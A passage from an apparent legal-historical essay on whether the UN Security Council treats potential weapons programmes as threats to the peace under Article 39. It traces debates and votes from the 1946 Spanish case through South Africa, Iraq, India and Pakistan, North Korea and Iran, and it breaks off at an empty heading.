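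Evatt called this explanation "substantially correct". On 18 June he went further and told the Council that the disagreement with Poland was not really about legal interpretation. Depending on the circumstances, he said, a threat could exist long before any breach of the peace, but the evidence did not show one in this case: "It is a question of evidence, a question of proving things." He said some of the statements originally made to the Council "have not been borne out", without specifying which. New evidence might justify a different finding later.

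Evatt wanted strong evidence because once the Council finds a threat, he said, it may use either Article 41 or Article 42, and other states must then carry out its orders. He was replying to Gromyko, who had described the measures in Article 41 as preventive and those in Article 42 as a response to a breach of the peace or aggression, so that breaking off relations need not lead to war. The Charter's text supports Evatt, since Article 42, like Article 39, covers maintaining peace as well as restoring it.

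Evatt's explanation makes the sub-committee's reading much less strict than the words "potential menace" suggest. The report's wording could mean that atomic research is only a potential menace until there is something closer to a weapon. Under Evatt's explanation, the Council could find a threat earlier if it had good enough proof of what the programme was for and how far it had gone.

The members of the sub-committee may not all have seen it that way. Lange had taken part in their discussions and still thought the report excluded potential threats as a matter of law. He repeated this on 18 June, after Evatt had endorsed Parodi's explanation. Evatt was also trying to win a unanimous vote, which gave him a reason to play down a legal disagreement. Still, he chaired the sub-committee and accepted the milder reading at two meetings, so anyone who cites the report for a strict rule has to explain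 why he did not defend one.

### The votes

On 18 June the Council voted on a British amendment and on the sub-committee's three recommendations. The amendment would have sent the case to the Assembly without recommending any action. Adoption at the time required seven of the eleven votes and no veto.

| Text | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British amendment | 2 | 6 | 3 | Rejected |
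| Endorse the declaration of 4 March | 10 | 1 | 0 | Vetoed |
| Send the case to the Assembly and recommend action | 9 | 1 | 1 | Vetoed |
| Inform UN members | 9 | 1 | 1 | Vetoed |
| All three recommendations together | 9 | 1 | 1 | Vetoed |

The Soviet Union cast the only vote against in each of the last four rows. It used its veto because it considered the proposal too weak. Gromyko thought that the Council should order the break in relations itself, and that passing a hard case to the Assembly would set a dangerous precedent. The British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, disliked the second recommendation but voted for it because he did not want to use Britain's veto against an overwhelming majority.

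The nine or ten votes in favour were for the recommendations, not for the narrow reading of Article 39. Lange had said on 6 June that members could adopt the recommendations without accepting the report's legal arguments, and he voted for them on that basis. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, likewise noted that the Council was not voting on the body of the report. The clearest supporter of the finding outside the sub-committee was the United States, whose delegate said twice that the regime's activities were not a threat to the peace that would justify action under Chapter VII. So even without the veto, the Council would have adopted a policy on Spain but left the meaning of Article 39 open.

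Lange then reintroduced the Polish draft with one change. It now asked the Council to act "in accordance with the authority vested in it" and no longer mentioned Articles 39 and 41. According to the UN Security Council's record, Lange still believed those articles applied but wanted to avoid another legal argument. The Council rejected the draft on 24 June. Because the draft no longer mentioned Article 39, that vote is not a ruling on potential threats either.

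On 26 June, after more Soviet vetoes, the Council adopted resolution 7, which kept the situation in Spain "under continuous observation". The preamble noted the sub-committee's opinion that the situation was likely to endanger peace, but left out its finding that there was no existing threat under Article 39. A state that wants to rely on this distinction today therefore has to cite the sub-committee's report rather than a Council decision, and one of the five governments on the sub-committee rejected the report's reading of Article 39.

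The Council took Spain off its agenda on 4 November, in resolution 10, and handed its records to the General Assembly. The Charter limits the Assembly's power to make recommendations on a matter the Council is still handling, so taking Spain off the agenda left the Assembly free to act. In December, the Assembly recommended that UN members recall their ambassadors from Madrid.

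## When did acquiring a weapon, rather than using it, become a threat?

The Security Council first found that acquiring weapons was a threat in November 1977, when it imposed a binding arms embargo on South Africa. It tied the finding to South Africa's behaviour, including repression at home and attacks on neighbouring states. In 1992, it called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat, but only in general terms. It did not determine that Iraq's nuclear programme was a threat to the peace when it dealt with the country's reactor in 1981, nor did it make that finding about India's or Pakistan's programme when it dealt with their nuclear tests in 1998.

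### South Africa before 1977

In March 1960, South African police killed unarmed demonstrators at Sharpeville. Twenty-nine states complained, and the UN Security Council, in *Resolution 134 (1960)*, recognised that the situation had led to international friction and "if continued might endanger" peace. The Council first mentioned South Africa's weapons in *Resolution 181 (1963)*, whose preamble notes a "recent arms build-up" and adds that the government was using some of the arms to enforce its racial policies. The resolution asked all states to stop selling arms to South Africa. After several states ignored this request, the Council repeated it in more detail in *Resolution 282 (1970)*.

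| Resolution | Description of the danger | Action on arms | Vote (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 (1960) | "might endanger" peace | None | 9–0–2 |
| 181 (1963) | "seriously disturbing" peace | Request to stop sales | 9–0–2 |
| 282 (1970) | "potential threat" | Request to tighten the embargo | 12–0–3 |
| 418 (1977) | "threat" | Binding embargo | Unanimous |

The 1970 wording resembles the "potential menace" that the sub-committee saw in Franco's Spain, and in both cases only recommendations followed. But in the next paragraph of the preamble, the Council called the arms build-up "a real threat to the security and sovereignty" of African states that opposed apartheid. It is hard to see how a real threat to several countries could be only a potential threat to international peace. The voting probably explains the wording better than the facts do. France, Britain and the United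 States abstained even on this text, and any of them could have vetoed a stronger one.

A confident forecast did not lead the Council to make a determination under Article 39 either. In resolution 417, adopted unanimously on 31 October 1977, the Council said it was convinced that repression in South Africa "will certainly lead to violent conflict and racial conflagration" with serious international repercussions, but it did not invoke Chapter VII. The UN Security Council's *2045th Meeting* (1977) records that France, Britain and the United States vetoed three further African drafts seeking mandatory sanctions at the same meeting.

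### What was the threat in resolution 418?

Four days later, all fifteen members voted for a compromise, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 418 (1977)*. In paragraph 1, the Council determined that South Africa's acquisition of "arms and related matériel" was a threat to the maintenance of international peace and security. It made this finding "having regard to the policies and acts of the South African Government". These were the first Chapter VII sanctions against a UN member. (The Council had earlier imposed sanctions on Rhodesia, which was not one.)

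Under this finding, the acquisition of arms was therefore a threat because of the conduct of the government acquiring them. The American delegate, Andrew Young, had explained the connection on 31 October, when he said he wanted to make sure that arms did not "add to a level of tension which is already endangering international peace". On this reasoning, another state could buy the same weapons without threatening the peace.

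Several delegates regarded the reference to conduct as essential. The UN Security Council's *2046th Meeting* (1977) records the debate after the vote, in which Radha Ramphul of Mauritius said that African members could hardly have accepted paragraph 1 if the preamble had not mentioned South Africa's military build-up and its "persistent acts of aggression". Pakistan's delegate welcomed the resolution for recognising that South Africa's policies and acts were themselves a threat. Britain's delegate, Ivor Richard, said that paragraph 1 reflected the British view of the threat, but that Britain did not read "acts of aggression" in the technical sense of Article 39.

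The Council probably focused on acquisition more because of the sanctions it was choosing than because of any theory about capability. If it had found that apartheid itself was the threat, the Western members would have had more difficulty continuing to resist economic sanctions. A finding about arms justified an arms embargo and not much more. So the phrase that seems most useful for arguing that capability is a threat may have come from governments that wanted a narrow finding.

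The timing also suggests that conduct was decisive. South Africa had been building up its forces since at least 1963 and, Benin complained, was already militarily self-sufficient by 1977. The change came on 19 October that year, when the government cracked down on 18 organisations and two newspapers. Young said that these measures had "created a new situation", and the West German delegate described the embargo as a response to them.

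### How much did the nuclear "threshold" matter?

In the preamble to resolution 418, the Council also said it was gravely concerned that South Africa was "at the threshold of producing nuclear weapons". This danger was prospective, because the weapons did not exist yet. If the Council had based its determination on this danger, resolution 418 would strongly support acting against a weapon before anyone has built it.

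Some evidence suggests that it did. After listing all its concerns, including this one, the Council wrote that it was "therefore" acting under Chapter VII, and Ramphul told members to read the preamble and the operative paragraphs together. In paragraph 4, the Council also decided that all states must not help South Africa make or develop nuclear weapons. That order is binding, and only the finding in paragraph 1 could support it.

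However, paragraph 1 of resolution 418 does not mention nuclear weapons, and paragraph 2 lists only conventional items, such as ammunition, military vehicles and police equipment, among the banned supplies. When the Council recalled its determination five weeks later, in resolution 421, it repeated the words about policies and acts but left out the nuclear concern. In 1980, the Council's committee monitoring the embargo identified two main objectives in the preamble to resolution 418, both about making the embargo stronger and universal.

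Governments also disagreed about how worrying the nuclear evidence was. The South African prime minister, John Vorster, had given President Carter assurances about the programme. Young said the United States took them seriously, and proposed dealing with the risk by other means, such as getting South Africa to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. Pakistan's delegate thought no unilateral assurance could remove the suspicion while the facilities stayed closed to inspection. President F. W. de Klerk confirmed the suspicion in 1993, when he disclosed that South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them.

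The determination would make sense without the nuclear concern, and nothing in the text indicates that the Council would have made it on the nuclear concern alone. Paragraph 4 is the more useful precedent because it shows that once the Council has found a present threat, it can order measures aimed partly at a weapon that does not exist. But the order applied to South Africa's potential helpers, and the Council did not forbid South Africa itself to build a bomb.

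### Iraq's reactor

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel said Iraq would have used it to make nuclear bombs, and claimed to have acted in self-defence. Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

The Council said that the Israeli attack had created a danger to international peace and security, but it did not describe the reactor as dangerous. It recognised "the inalienable sovereign right of Iraq and all other States" to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and considered Iraq entitled to redress for the damage. This counts against treating capability alone as a threat, because a reactor can bring a state closer to a bomb whatever its government intends. If that were enough to constitute a threat, the Council could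 not easily have said that every state had a right to a peaceful nuclear programme.

But the Council recognised this right only for peaceful programmes consistent with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It also relied on the facts that Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and had accepted safeguards (inspections and checks on nuclear material) on all its nuclear activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the checks, had testified that the safeguards were working satisfactorily. Its head, Sigvard Eklund, addressed the Council on the day of the vote. Without the IAEA's testimony, members might have been less willing to treat the reactor as harmless.

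Resolution 487 also concerned a different question from the one in Article 39. The Council was judging whether Israel could bomb the reactor, and nobody had asked it to impose sanctions on Iraq. A danger too remote to justify an attack by one state might still justify action by the Council. So the resolution is good evidence that an inspected civilian programme is not a threat merely because it could help a state build a bomb, but much weaker evidence about a programme that a state hides from inspectors.

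Israel itself had not joined the NPT and had facilities that no inspector could visit. The Council noted this and called on Israel "urgently" to accept safeguards, but did not find that the facilities were a threat. The lack of a finding is only weak evidence about the law, because the United States could have vetoed one for political reasons.

### The 1992 statement on proliferation

On 31 January 1992, the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. In a presidential statement, issued as *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), the members declared that the "proliferation of all weapons of mass destruction" was a threat to international peace and security. They did not mention any aggression, repression or attack in that passage. Of all the texts discussed here, this one most strongly supports the view that acquiring a weapon can itself be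 a threat.

The presidential statement's passage on proliferation has limited legal force. Sievers and Daws argue that a presidential statement can bind states when its wording is mandatory, but this passage orders no state to do anything. The Council's members "commit themselves" to working against the spread of weapons technology and promise "appropriate measures" if the IAEA notifies them of violations. These are political promises about what the Council will do. A government could cite them to ask for action, but not to claim that the Council had already imposed a duty on a particular country.

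It is also doubtful whether the members meant to make a determination under Article 39. Earlier in the same statement, they said that non-military sources of instability "have become threats to peace and security", but left these problems to the UN membership as a whole, so they did not use "threat" only for dangers that called for enforcement. But they promised to act themselves on proliferation, which suggests that they saw this threat as closer to the Council's own powers.

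The statement does not specify which states it covers. "Proliferation" could mean each new acquisition of a weapon, or the worldwide spread of weapons as a whole. On the second reading, one country's programme contributes to the threat but is not necessarily a threat by itself. The United Nations' summary of practice fits the second reading better, since it lists proliferation separately from threats in particular countries. India's prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, attended the meeting, and the statement needed India's consent. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and had refused to join the NPT, so Rao probably did not read the statement as a finding against India.

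The promise about IAEA violations is more specific. British Prime Minister John Major, who chaired the meeting, said that behind its diplomatic language the statement had a "hard cutting edge" for use against states that broke their obligations. But a government that had never accepted those obligations could build a bomb without committing a violation for the IAEA to report. In resolution 1540 (2004), the Council repeated the general finding and acted under Chapter VII, but again it did not single out a state.

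### The Indian and Pakistani tests

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Neither country was a party to the NPT. Costa Rica, Japan, Slovenia and Sweden sponsored a draft resolution (United Nations, 1998), which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 6 June (Acronym Institute, *6 June Security Council Resolution, 8 June Indian Response*, 1998).

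The preamble to *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* repeats the 1992 sentence on proliferation. In it, the Council also expressed grave concern at the "challenge" that the tests posed to efforts to strengthen the non-proliferation regime. In the operative part, the Council condemned the tests, demanded that both countries refrain from further ones and called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons. It did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions.

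The Council thus came very close to a determination. It put the general statement that proliferation is a threat to the peace next to the fact that two states had just shown they could explode nuclear weapons. It seems to follow that the two states had created such a threat, but it did not draw that conclusion. The Council had been similarly careful in 1981, when it called Israel's attack a serious threat to the IAEA's safeguards regime. That regime is a system of treaties and inspections, and a threat to it is not necessarily a threat to the peace.

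The members may still have thought the tests dangerous. They may have believed that sanctions would not make India or Pakistan give up its weapons, or disagreed about what to do next. But a lawyer who cites the 1992 statement as proof that every new nuclear power threatens the peace has to explain why the Council did not make that finding in 1998, when it was dealing with two new nuclear powers.

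### Conduct or capability?

| State and year | Nuclear capability | All nuclear sites under inspection? | Conduct at issue | Threat found under Chapter VII? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1977 | "Threshold" of producing weapons | No | Repression and attacks on neighbours | Yes, in its acquisition of arms |
| Iraq, 1981 | Unfinished reactor | Yes | None | No |
| Israel, 1981 | Weapons widely suspected | No | Air attack on Iraq | No |
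| India and Pakistan, 1998 | Tested weapons | No | Nuclear tests | No |

South Africa faced a determination when its nuclear weapons were still only expected, while India and Pakistan did not, even though their weapons demonstrably worked. Capability therefore did not decide these cases. The most obvious difference is South Africa's record of violence. Iraq had also just used force when the Council ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction after its 1990 invasion of Kuwait.

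Such conduct did not always lead to sanctions, however. Israel had bombed another country and had uninspected nuclear facilities, but the Council only condemned the attack and asked for inspections. The permanent members' interests clearly affected which cases led to sanctions, so four or five cases cannot establish a legal rule.

Nuclear tests also blur the distinction between conduct and capability. A test is an act the Council can condemn, but it is alarming mainly because of what it reveals about the government's weapons. South Africa's raids on its neighbours, by contrast, showed how it was prepared to use the arms it had. None of these decisions deals with a state that is secretly building a bomb but has not attacked anyone or tested a weapon.

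## How did the Council treat North Korea before its first nuclear test?

North Korea worked towards a nuclear bomb for years before it tested one. The Security Council first dealt with the programme in 1993 but did not determine that there was a threat until 14 October 2006, five days after the country announced its first test.

| Date | What North Korea did | What the Council adopted | What the text called the danger |
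|---|---|---|---|
| May 1993 | Gave notice of leaving the NPT | Resolution 825 (13–0–2) | Not described as a threat |
| March–June 1994 | Obstructed inspections | Presidential statements; no vote on sanctions | Not described as a threat |
| April 2003 | Left the NPT | Nothing | – |
| February 2005 | Said it had nuclear weapons | Nothing | – |
| 15 July 2006 | Launched seven missiles | Resolution 1695 (15–0) | Launches "jeopardize peace, stability and security" |
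| 6 October 2006 | Announced a nuclear test | Presidential statement | A test "would represent a clear threat" |
| 14 October 2006 | Said it had carried out the test | Resolution 1718 (15–0), under Chapter VII | "there is a clear threat" |

### Two withdrawals and no sanctions

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, which obliged it to accept IAEA inspections. On 12 March 1993, during a dispute over sites the inspectors wanted to see, it announced it would leave the treaty. In resolution 825, the Council called on it to reconsider and to honour its treaty obligations. China and Pakistan abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

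The dispute over inspections continued into the spring of 1994, when the United States wanted a binding resolution. China used the threat of its veto to get a moderately worded statement instead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *At UN, China Stalls US Drive for Action Against North Korea*. In June the United States proposed sanctions in two phases, according to The Independent's *Washington urges N Korea embargo*. The first phase consisted of an arms embargo and diplomatic isolation, and left out economic sanctions in the hope that China would not use its veto. The second would have frozen North Korean assets, but only if North Korea expelled the inspectors and the IAEA could no longer tell whether it was diverting plutonium to a bomb.

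The United States was therefore prepared to seek mandatory sanctions without a test or proof of a weapon, but the Council never voted on its proposal. Former US president Jimmy Carter arrived in Pyongyang on the day the United States announced the proposal, and talks led to an agreement in October that froze North Korea's nuclear programme in return for fuel and new reactors.

The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the fuel shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT after all. On 12 February the IAEA's governing board voted 31 to 0 to refer the case to the Council, with Russia and Cuba abstaining (Aita 2003). In its resolution, the board reported North Korea's non-compliance and the agency's "inability to verify non-diversion of nuclear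 material".

These were almost exactly the conditions that the United States had set in 1994 for freezing North Korea's assets. This time the Council did not even issue a statement. It sent the referral to its members' experts, and the permanent members then consulted for several weeks. At a closed meeting on 9 April, American officials wanted the Council to condemn North Korea, but China and Russia feared that this would escalate the crisis, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL (2003). "Condemnations would not help," said Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, who wanted direct talks between the United States and North Korea. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, called the outcome "acceptable". The withdrawal took effect on 10 April.

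### The missile launches of July 2006

On 5 July 2006, North Korea fired seven missiles into the sea, including a long-range Taepodong-2 that failed after about 40 seconds. Japan drafted a resolution with binding obligations under Chapter VII and a ban on exporting strategic materials to North Korea. Within two days, 13 of the Council's 15 members seemed ready to accept it, according to Security Council Report's *North Korea* (2006). Most of them thought the launches had clearly crossed the threshold for Chapter VII, because the Council had already called the spread of nuclear weapons and their means of delivery a threat in resolution 1540.

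The draft had more than enough votes, but China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, said his government had instructed him to veto it. China objected to the use of Chapter VII, the mandatory sanctions, and the finding that the launches threatened international peace and security. The New York Sun's *Red China-Russia Plan For North Korea Drops Military Threat*, an Associated Press report, says China and Russia left all three out of a rival draft.

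The Council unanimously adopted a compromise on 15 July. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1695 (2006)* (2006) uses the word "jeopardize" instead of "threaten" to describe the launches' effect on peace. The Council invoked its "special responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security", which resembles the wording of Article 24, instead of Chapter VII. But it also used mandatory language, demanding that North Korea suspend its missile programme and requiring all states to keep missile technology out of the country and stop money from reaching its weapons programmes.

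Under the test in the Namibia opinion, the words "demands" and "requires" suggest that these orders were binding. The debate after the vote, recorded in the UN Security Council's *5490th meeting* (2006), also suggests this. Japan's vice-minister for foreign affairs, Shintaro Ito, called the measures binding under the Charter, and China and Russia neither endorsed nor disputed that description. The resolution is therefore fairly good support for Pobjie's view that the Council can give binding, non-coercive orders without finding a threat to the peace.

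Governments disagreed about how much the resolution required. Kerr reports in *Security Council Condemns NK Missile Tests* that an American Treasury official called its financial provisions "quite broad", while South Korea's foreign minister planned no additional steps.

### What did the members argue in July?

Ito said that the launches were in themselves a direct threat to Japan, made far more serious by North Korea's claim to have nuclear weapons. The American ambassador, John Bolton, warned against looking at the missiles "in isolation from North Korea's unrelenting pursuit of a nuclear-weapons capability". He listed the secret enrichment, the expelled inspectors, the withdrawal from the NPT and the claim to have weapons, and added that North Korea sold missile technology. France cited the same combination of facts and traced the Council's responsibility to its 1992 presidential statement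 on proliferation.

Japan and the United States argued from present facts to future harm. They did not say that an attack was near, and their argument did not require the Council to wait for proof of a working warhead.

Bolton also told the Council that, by condemning the launches, it was affirming that they "threaten international peace and security". The resolution contains no such finding. Bolton had complained during the negotiations that the Chinese and Russian draft left it out, and the compromise did not restore it.

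China and Russia spoke almost entirely about the effects of the Council's response. Wang said forcing a vote on a divisive draft would aggravate the situation and create "enormous obstacles" for the six-party talks, in which China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States were negotiating with North Korea over its nuclear programme. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, would have preferred a presidential statement, and said the aim was to bring North Korea back to the talks and to its moratorium on missile tests, not to threaten it with isolation. Neither argued that the danger was too distant or uncertain to count as a threat.

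China's private objection to the finding could still have rested on a legal view of that kind. But Kerr reports that China and Russia worried that Japan's draft could lead to punitive measures. A government that wanted to prevent sanctions therefore had reason to oppose a determination, whatever it thought of the danger.

North Korea's ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, called the launches routine exercises and said that no treaty prohibited them. He may have been right about the treaties, but a threat to the peace does not have to involve a breach of law. He also argued that his country's missiles kept the peace by deterring an American attack.

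### From "would represent" to "there is"

On 3 October 2006, North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear weapon. Three days later, the Council replied with a presidential statement urging it not to go ahead (United Nations, *In Presidential Statement, Security Council Urges Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2006). The Council said that a test, "if carried out", would "represent a clear threat to international peace and security", and that it would then "act consistent with its responsibility under the Charter".

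North Korea announced on 9 October that it had carried out the test. On 14 October the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718 (United Nations, 2006). At the end of the preamble, the Council expressed concern that the claimed test had "generated increased tension in the region and beyond", and determined "therefore that there is a clear threat to international peace and security". It then invoked Chapter VII and Article 41. The determination does not use the exact phrase "threat to the peace", but the reference to Chapter VII leaves little doubt that the Council was applying Article 39. The Council never made such an explicit finding about Iran's nuclear programme.

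The resolution ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and its missile programme. Other states had to stop supplying it with heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. They also had to freeze the assets of people and companies supporting the weapons programmes and bar the people responsible from travelling.

### Did the test change the danger or the votes?

A lawyer could explain the sequence by saying that the test turned a possible danger into an existing one. Before October, outsiders did not know whether North Korea had turned its nuclear material or know-how into a working weapon. Christopher Hill, the American diplomat responsible for the region, told the Senate in July that there was no evidence that it had any weapons, despite its claims. A test would remove much of that doubt. Argentina's delegate said on 14 October that the test had shown that North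 Korea possessed nuclear devices, and Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2006) describes the test as the moment when the country "abandoned any semblance of ambiguity".

The presidential statement of 6 October also fits this explanation. It described the threat as a future one, and it needed the consent of every member, including those that had been ready in July to find a threat.

But the wording of resolution 1718 fits less well. The Council referred to a test that North Korea "claimed" to have conducted, and it voted two days before the American government publicly confirmed a nuclear explosion. The Council inferred the threat from the tension the claim had caused, not from proof that the bomb worked. An underground explosion also did not show that North Korea could deliver a bomb. According to assessments from that summer that Kerr cites, the country did not appear able to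 fit a nuclear warhead to its longer-range missiles.

If a threat to the peace only has to exist now, and the harm can come later, the Council also seems to have had enough facts to find one before the test. By 6 October, North Korea had left the NPT, expelled the inspectors, said that it had nuclear weapons, launched missiles and announced that it would carry out a nuclear test. In its presidential statement, the Council itself referred to North Korea's "threat of a nuclear weapon test".

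India and Pakistan are a further difficulty, since the Council made no determination after their 1998 tests. Neither had ever joined the NPT, whereas North Korea had joined, broken its obligations and left, and resolution 1718 relies heavily on that history. This may justify treating the countries differently, but it means that a test alone was not enough for a determination.

The political explanation is that most members had accepted the case for Chapter VII by July, and that the test only removed the objections of the states holding a veto. This explains the timing better. China had resisted binding action in 1994, blocked a statement in 2003 and threatened a veto in July 2006, while North Korea's capability grew from a suspected programme to a claimed arsenal. China's main argument throughout was that pressure would spoil the chance of a negotiated solution. The test weakened that argument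 and embarrassed China, which had publicly opposed the test. Wang complained that North Korea had acted "flagrantly" and "in disregard of the common opposition of the international community".

Even then, China and Russia kept some of their objections. The Council limited the measures to Article 41, which does not cover force, and only "called upon" states to inspect cargo going to and from North Korea. Wang said that China did not approve of the inspections.

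The political explanation is incomplete, because China and Russia had agreed before the test that a test would be a clear threat and would have found it awkward to deny this afterwards. A test happens on a particular day and seismologists can detect it, while the move from research to a bomb is gradual and secret. A test is therefore a convenient threshold for fifteen governments that have to agree, but Article 39 does not require a test.

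### What did waiting cost?

In 1993 the Council could ask North Korea to stay in a treaty that prohibited it from making a bomb. In October 2006 it had to order the country to give up bombs it said it already had, which is much harder to enforce. A government that has already done the work of building a weapon has less to gain by stopping, and other states have to be more careful about using force against it.

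An earlier determination might not have prevented the bomb. North Korea carried out five more tests between 2009 and 2017 despite increasingly severe sanctions, so it might have defied earlier ones too. The 1994 crisis is evidence in favour of waiting. The prospect of sanctions, combined with an offer, produced a freeze that kept North Korea from making plutonium for about eight years, and the Council did not have to find a threat to the peace first.

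The Council's inaction in 2003 is harder to defend. The inspectors had left, the IAEA had referred the case to the Council, and American officials said that North Korea had restarted its reactor and was preparing to extract plutonium. The talks that China and Russia preferred did not stop the weapons programme. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea has now assembled around 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 30 more.

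### The sanctions since 2006

After North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009, the Council determined in resolution 1874 that there "continues to exist a clear threat" (Nautilus Institute, *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*). It also created a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. The panel stopped work at the end of April.

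Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. In late October 2026, those countries and the European Union issued a statement citing the team's findings and backing continued enforcement of the sanctions. North Korea called the statement a "strategic failure" and said sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

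The UN sanctions themselves remain in force. The committee that the Council created under resolution 1718 amended its sanctions list on 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). The panel's mandate needed regular renewal, so Russia could end it with a single vote. But the sanctions have no expiry date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

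## Did the Council ever find that Iran's nuclear programme was a threat?

The Security Council never expressly found that Iran's nuclear programme was a threat to the peace. But between 2006 and 2010 it adopted five resolutions under Chapter VII that ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium or imposed sanctions because it had not stopped. Iran had not built a nuclear weapon, so these resolutions are the closest precedent for binding action against a weapon that does not exist. Their value as a precedent depends on why the Council made no express finding.

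Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The same machines can make fuel for a power station or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. In 2002, governments learned that Iran had failed to report nuclear activities to the IAEA for nearly two decades. Iran agreed in November 2003 to suspend enrichment while it negotiated with France, Germany and Britain. According to *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims* (Reed, 2006), Iran broke the terms intermittently, made a more specific agreement a year later, and breached that in August 2005 by removing the IAEA's seals from a plant at Esfahan.

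The IAEA's board took the case to the Council in February 2006. On 6 June, the five permanent members and Germany offered Iran civilian reactors, guaranteed fuel supplies and trade benefits if it suspended enrichment again. Iran said it would reply by 22 August, but the Council voted on 31 July.

### The wording of the five resolutions

The United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006) gives the text of resolution 1696. The preamble starts by recalling the right of NPT members to peaceful nuclear energy. It then lists what worried the Council:

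- After more than three years of effort, the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.
- Some of the outstanding issues "could have a military nuclear dimension".
- Iran had resumed work on enrichment.
- It had stopped cooperating under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

The Council wrote that it was "concerned by the proliferation risks presented by the Iranian nuclear programme" where it would normally make a determination under Article 39. It also said that it was "determined to prevent an aggravation of the situation", but "determined" there means "resolved" and does not refer to an Article 39 determination. It then acted under Article 40, on provisional measures, "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". In paragraph 2, it demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing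 (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel), including research. In paragraph 8, it said it intended to adopt sanctions under Article 41 if Iran had not complied by 31 August.

"Proliferation risks" is a weaker phrase than "proliferation", which the Council had called a threat to international peace and security in its 1992 statement. A risk of proliferation is only a chance that such a threat will arise or grow. The Council could have linked the risks to a threat by recalling the 1992 statement or resolution 1540, but it cited neither.

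Iran did not suspend enrichment, and on 23 December the Council imposed sanctions in resolution 1737, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006). The Council again expressed concern at "proliferation risks", and added Iran's "continuing failure" to meet the IAEA board's requirements and comply with resolution 1696. It acted under Article 41 to persuade Iran to comply and to "constrain Iran's development of sensitive technologies". States had to stop supplying Iran with equipment for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and had to freeze the assets of people and companies involved.

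The Council used the same formula in resolution 1747, which the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007) reproduces. In 2008 and 2010 it again did not determine that the programme was a threat to the peace. The US State Department's summary, *UN Security Council Resolution 1803*, likewise attributes the 2008 sanctions to the programme's proliferation risks and Iran's failure to suspend its sensitive activities.

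| Resolution | Article invoked | Main new step | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Express finding of a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 (July 2006) | 40 | Order to suspend enrichment | 14–1–0 | No |
| 1737 (December 2006) | 41 | Nuclear and missile trade ban, asset freezes | 15–0–0 | No |
| 1747 (March 2007) | 41 | Ban on Iranian arms exports | 15–0–0 | No |
| 1803 (March 2008) | 41 | Wider travel and financial restrictions | 14–0–1 | No |
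| 1929 (June 2010) | 41 | Wider arms embargo, shipping and banking restrictions | 12–2–1 | No |

Indonesia abstained in 2008. In 2010, Brazil and Turkey voted against and Lebanon abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010) reports that these three thought a declaration recently agreed in Tehran could help diplomacy. They objected to using sanctions at that moment, and their objection did not depend on the lack of an Article 39 determination.

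### Who removed the finding, and why?

The omission was deliberate. *Commentary on Security Council* (Spies and Burroughs, 2006) compares resolution 1696 with its drafts. A May draft referred to Article 39, and in earlier versions of the preamble the Council was "mindful" of the threat presented by Iran's programme. The sponsors dropped both, and the final text does not contain the word "threat". Russia reportedly wanted the reference to Article 39 removed so that nobody could use the resolution as a step towards war.

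The speeches after the vote support this explanation. Churkin, the Russian ambassador, said it was crucial that any further measures under the resolution ruled out military force. Tanzania's delegate said he had voted in favour essentially for that reason. The United States and Britain had relied on old Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq three years earlier, and several members did not want to help anyone make a similar argument about Iran.

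A determination would not have authorised force by itself, because the Council would still have had to authorise it under Article 42. The omission therefore gave Iran little additional legal protection. It mainly helped Iran politically, because a government planning an attack could not claim that the Council had already declared Iran a threat.

The Council clearly knew how to write a determination if it wanted one, since it had found "a clear threat" in North Korea's case in October 2006, ten weeks before it imposed sanctions on Iran. China and Russia also made different concessions in the two cases. In July 2006, they accepted mandatory language on North Korea's missiles without Chapter VII. Sixteen days later, they accepted Chapter VII for Iran, still without finding a threat.

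### Can a finding be implied?

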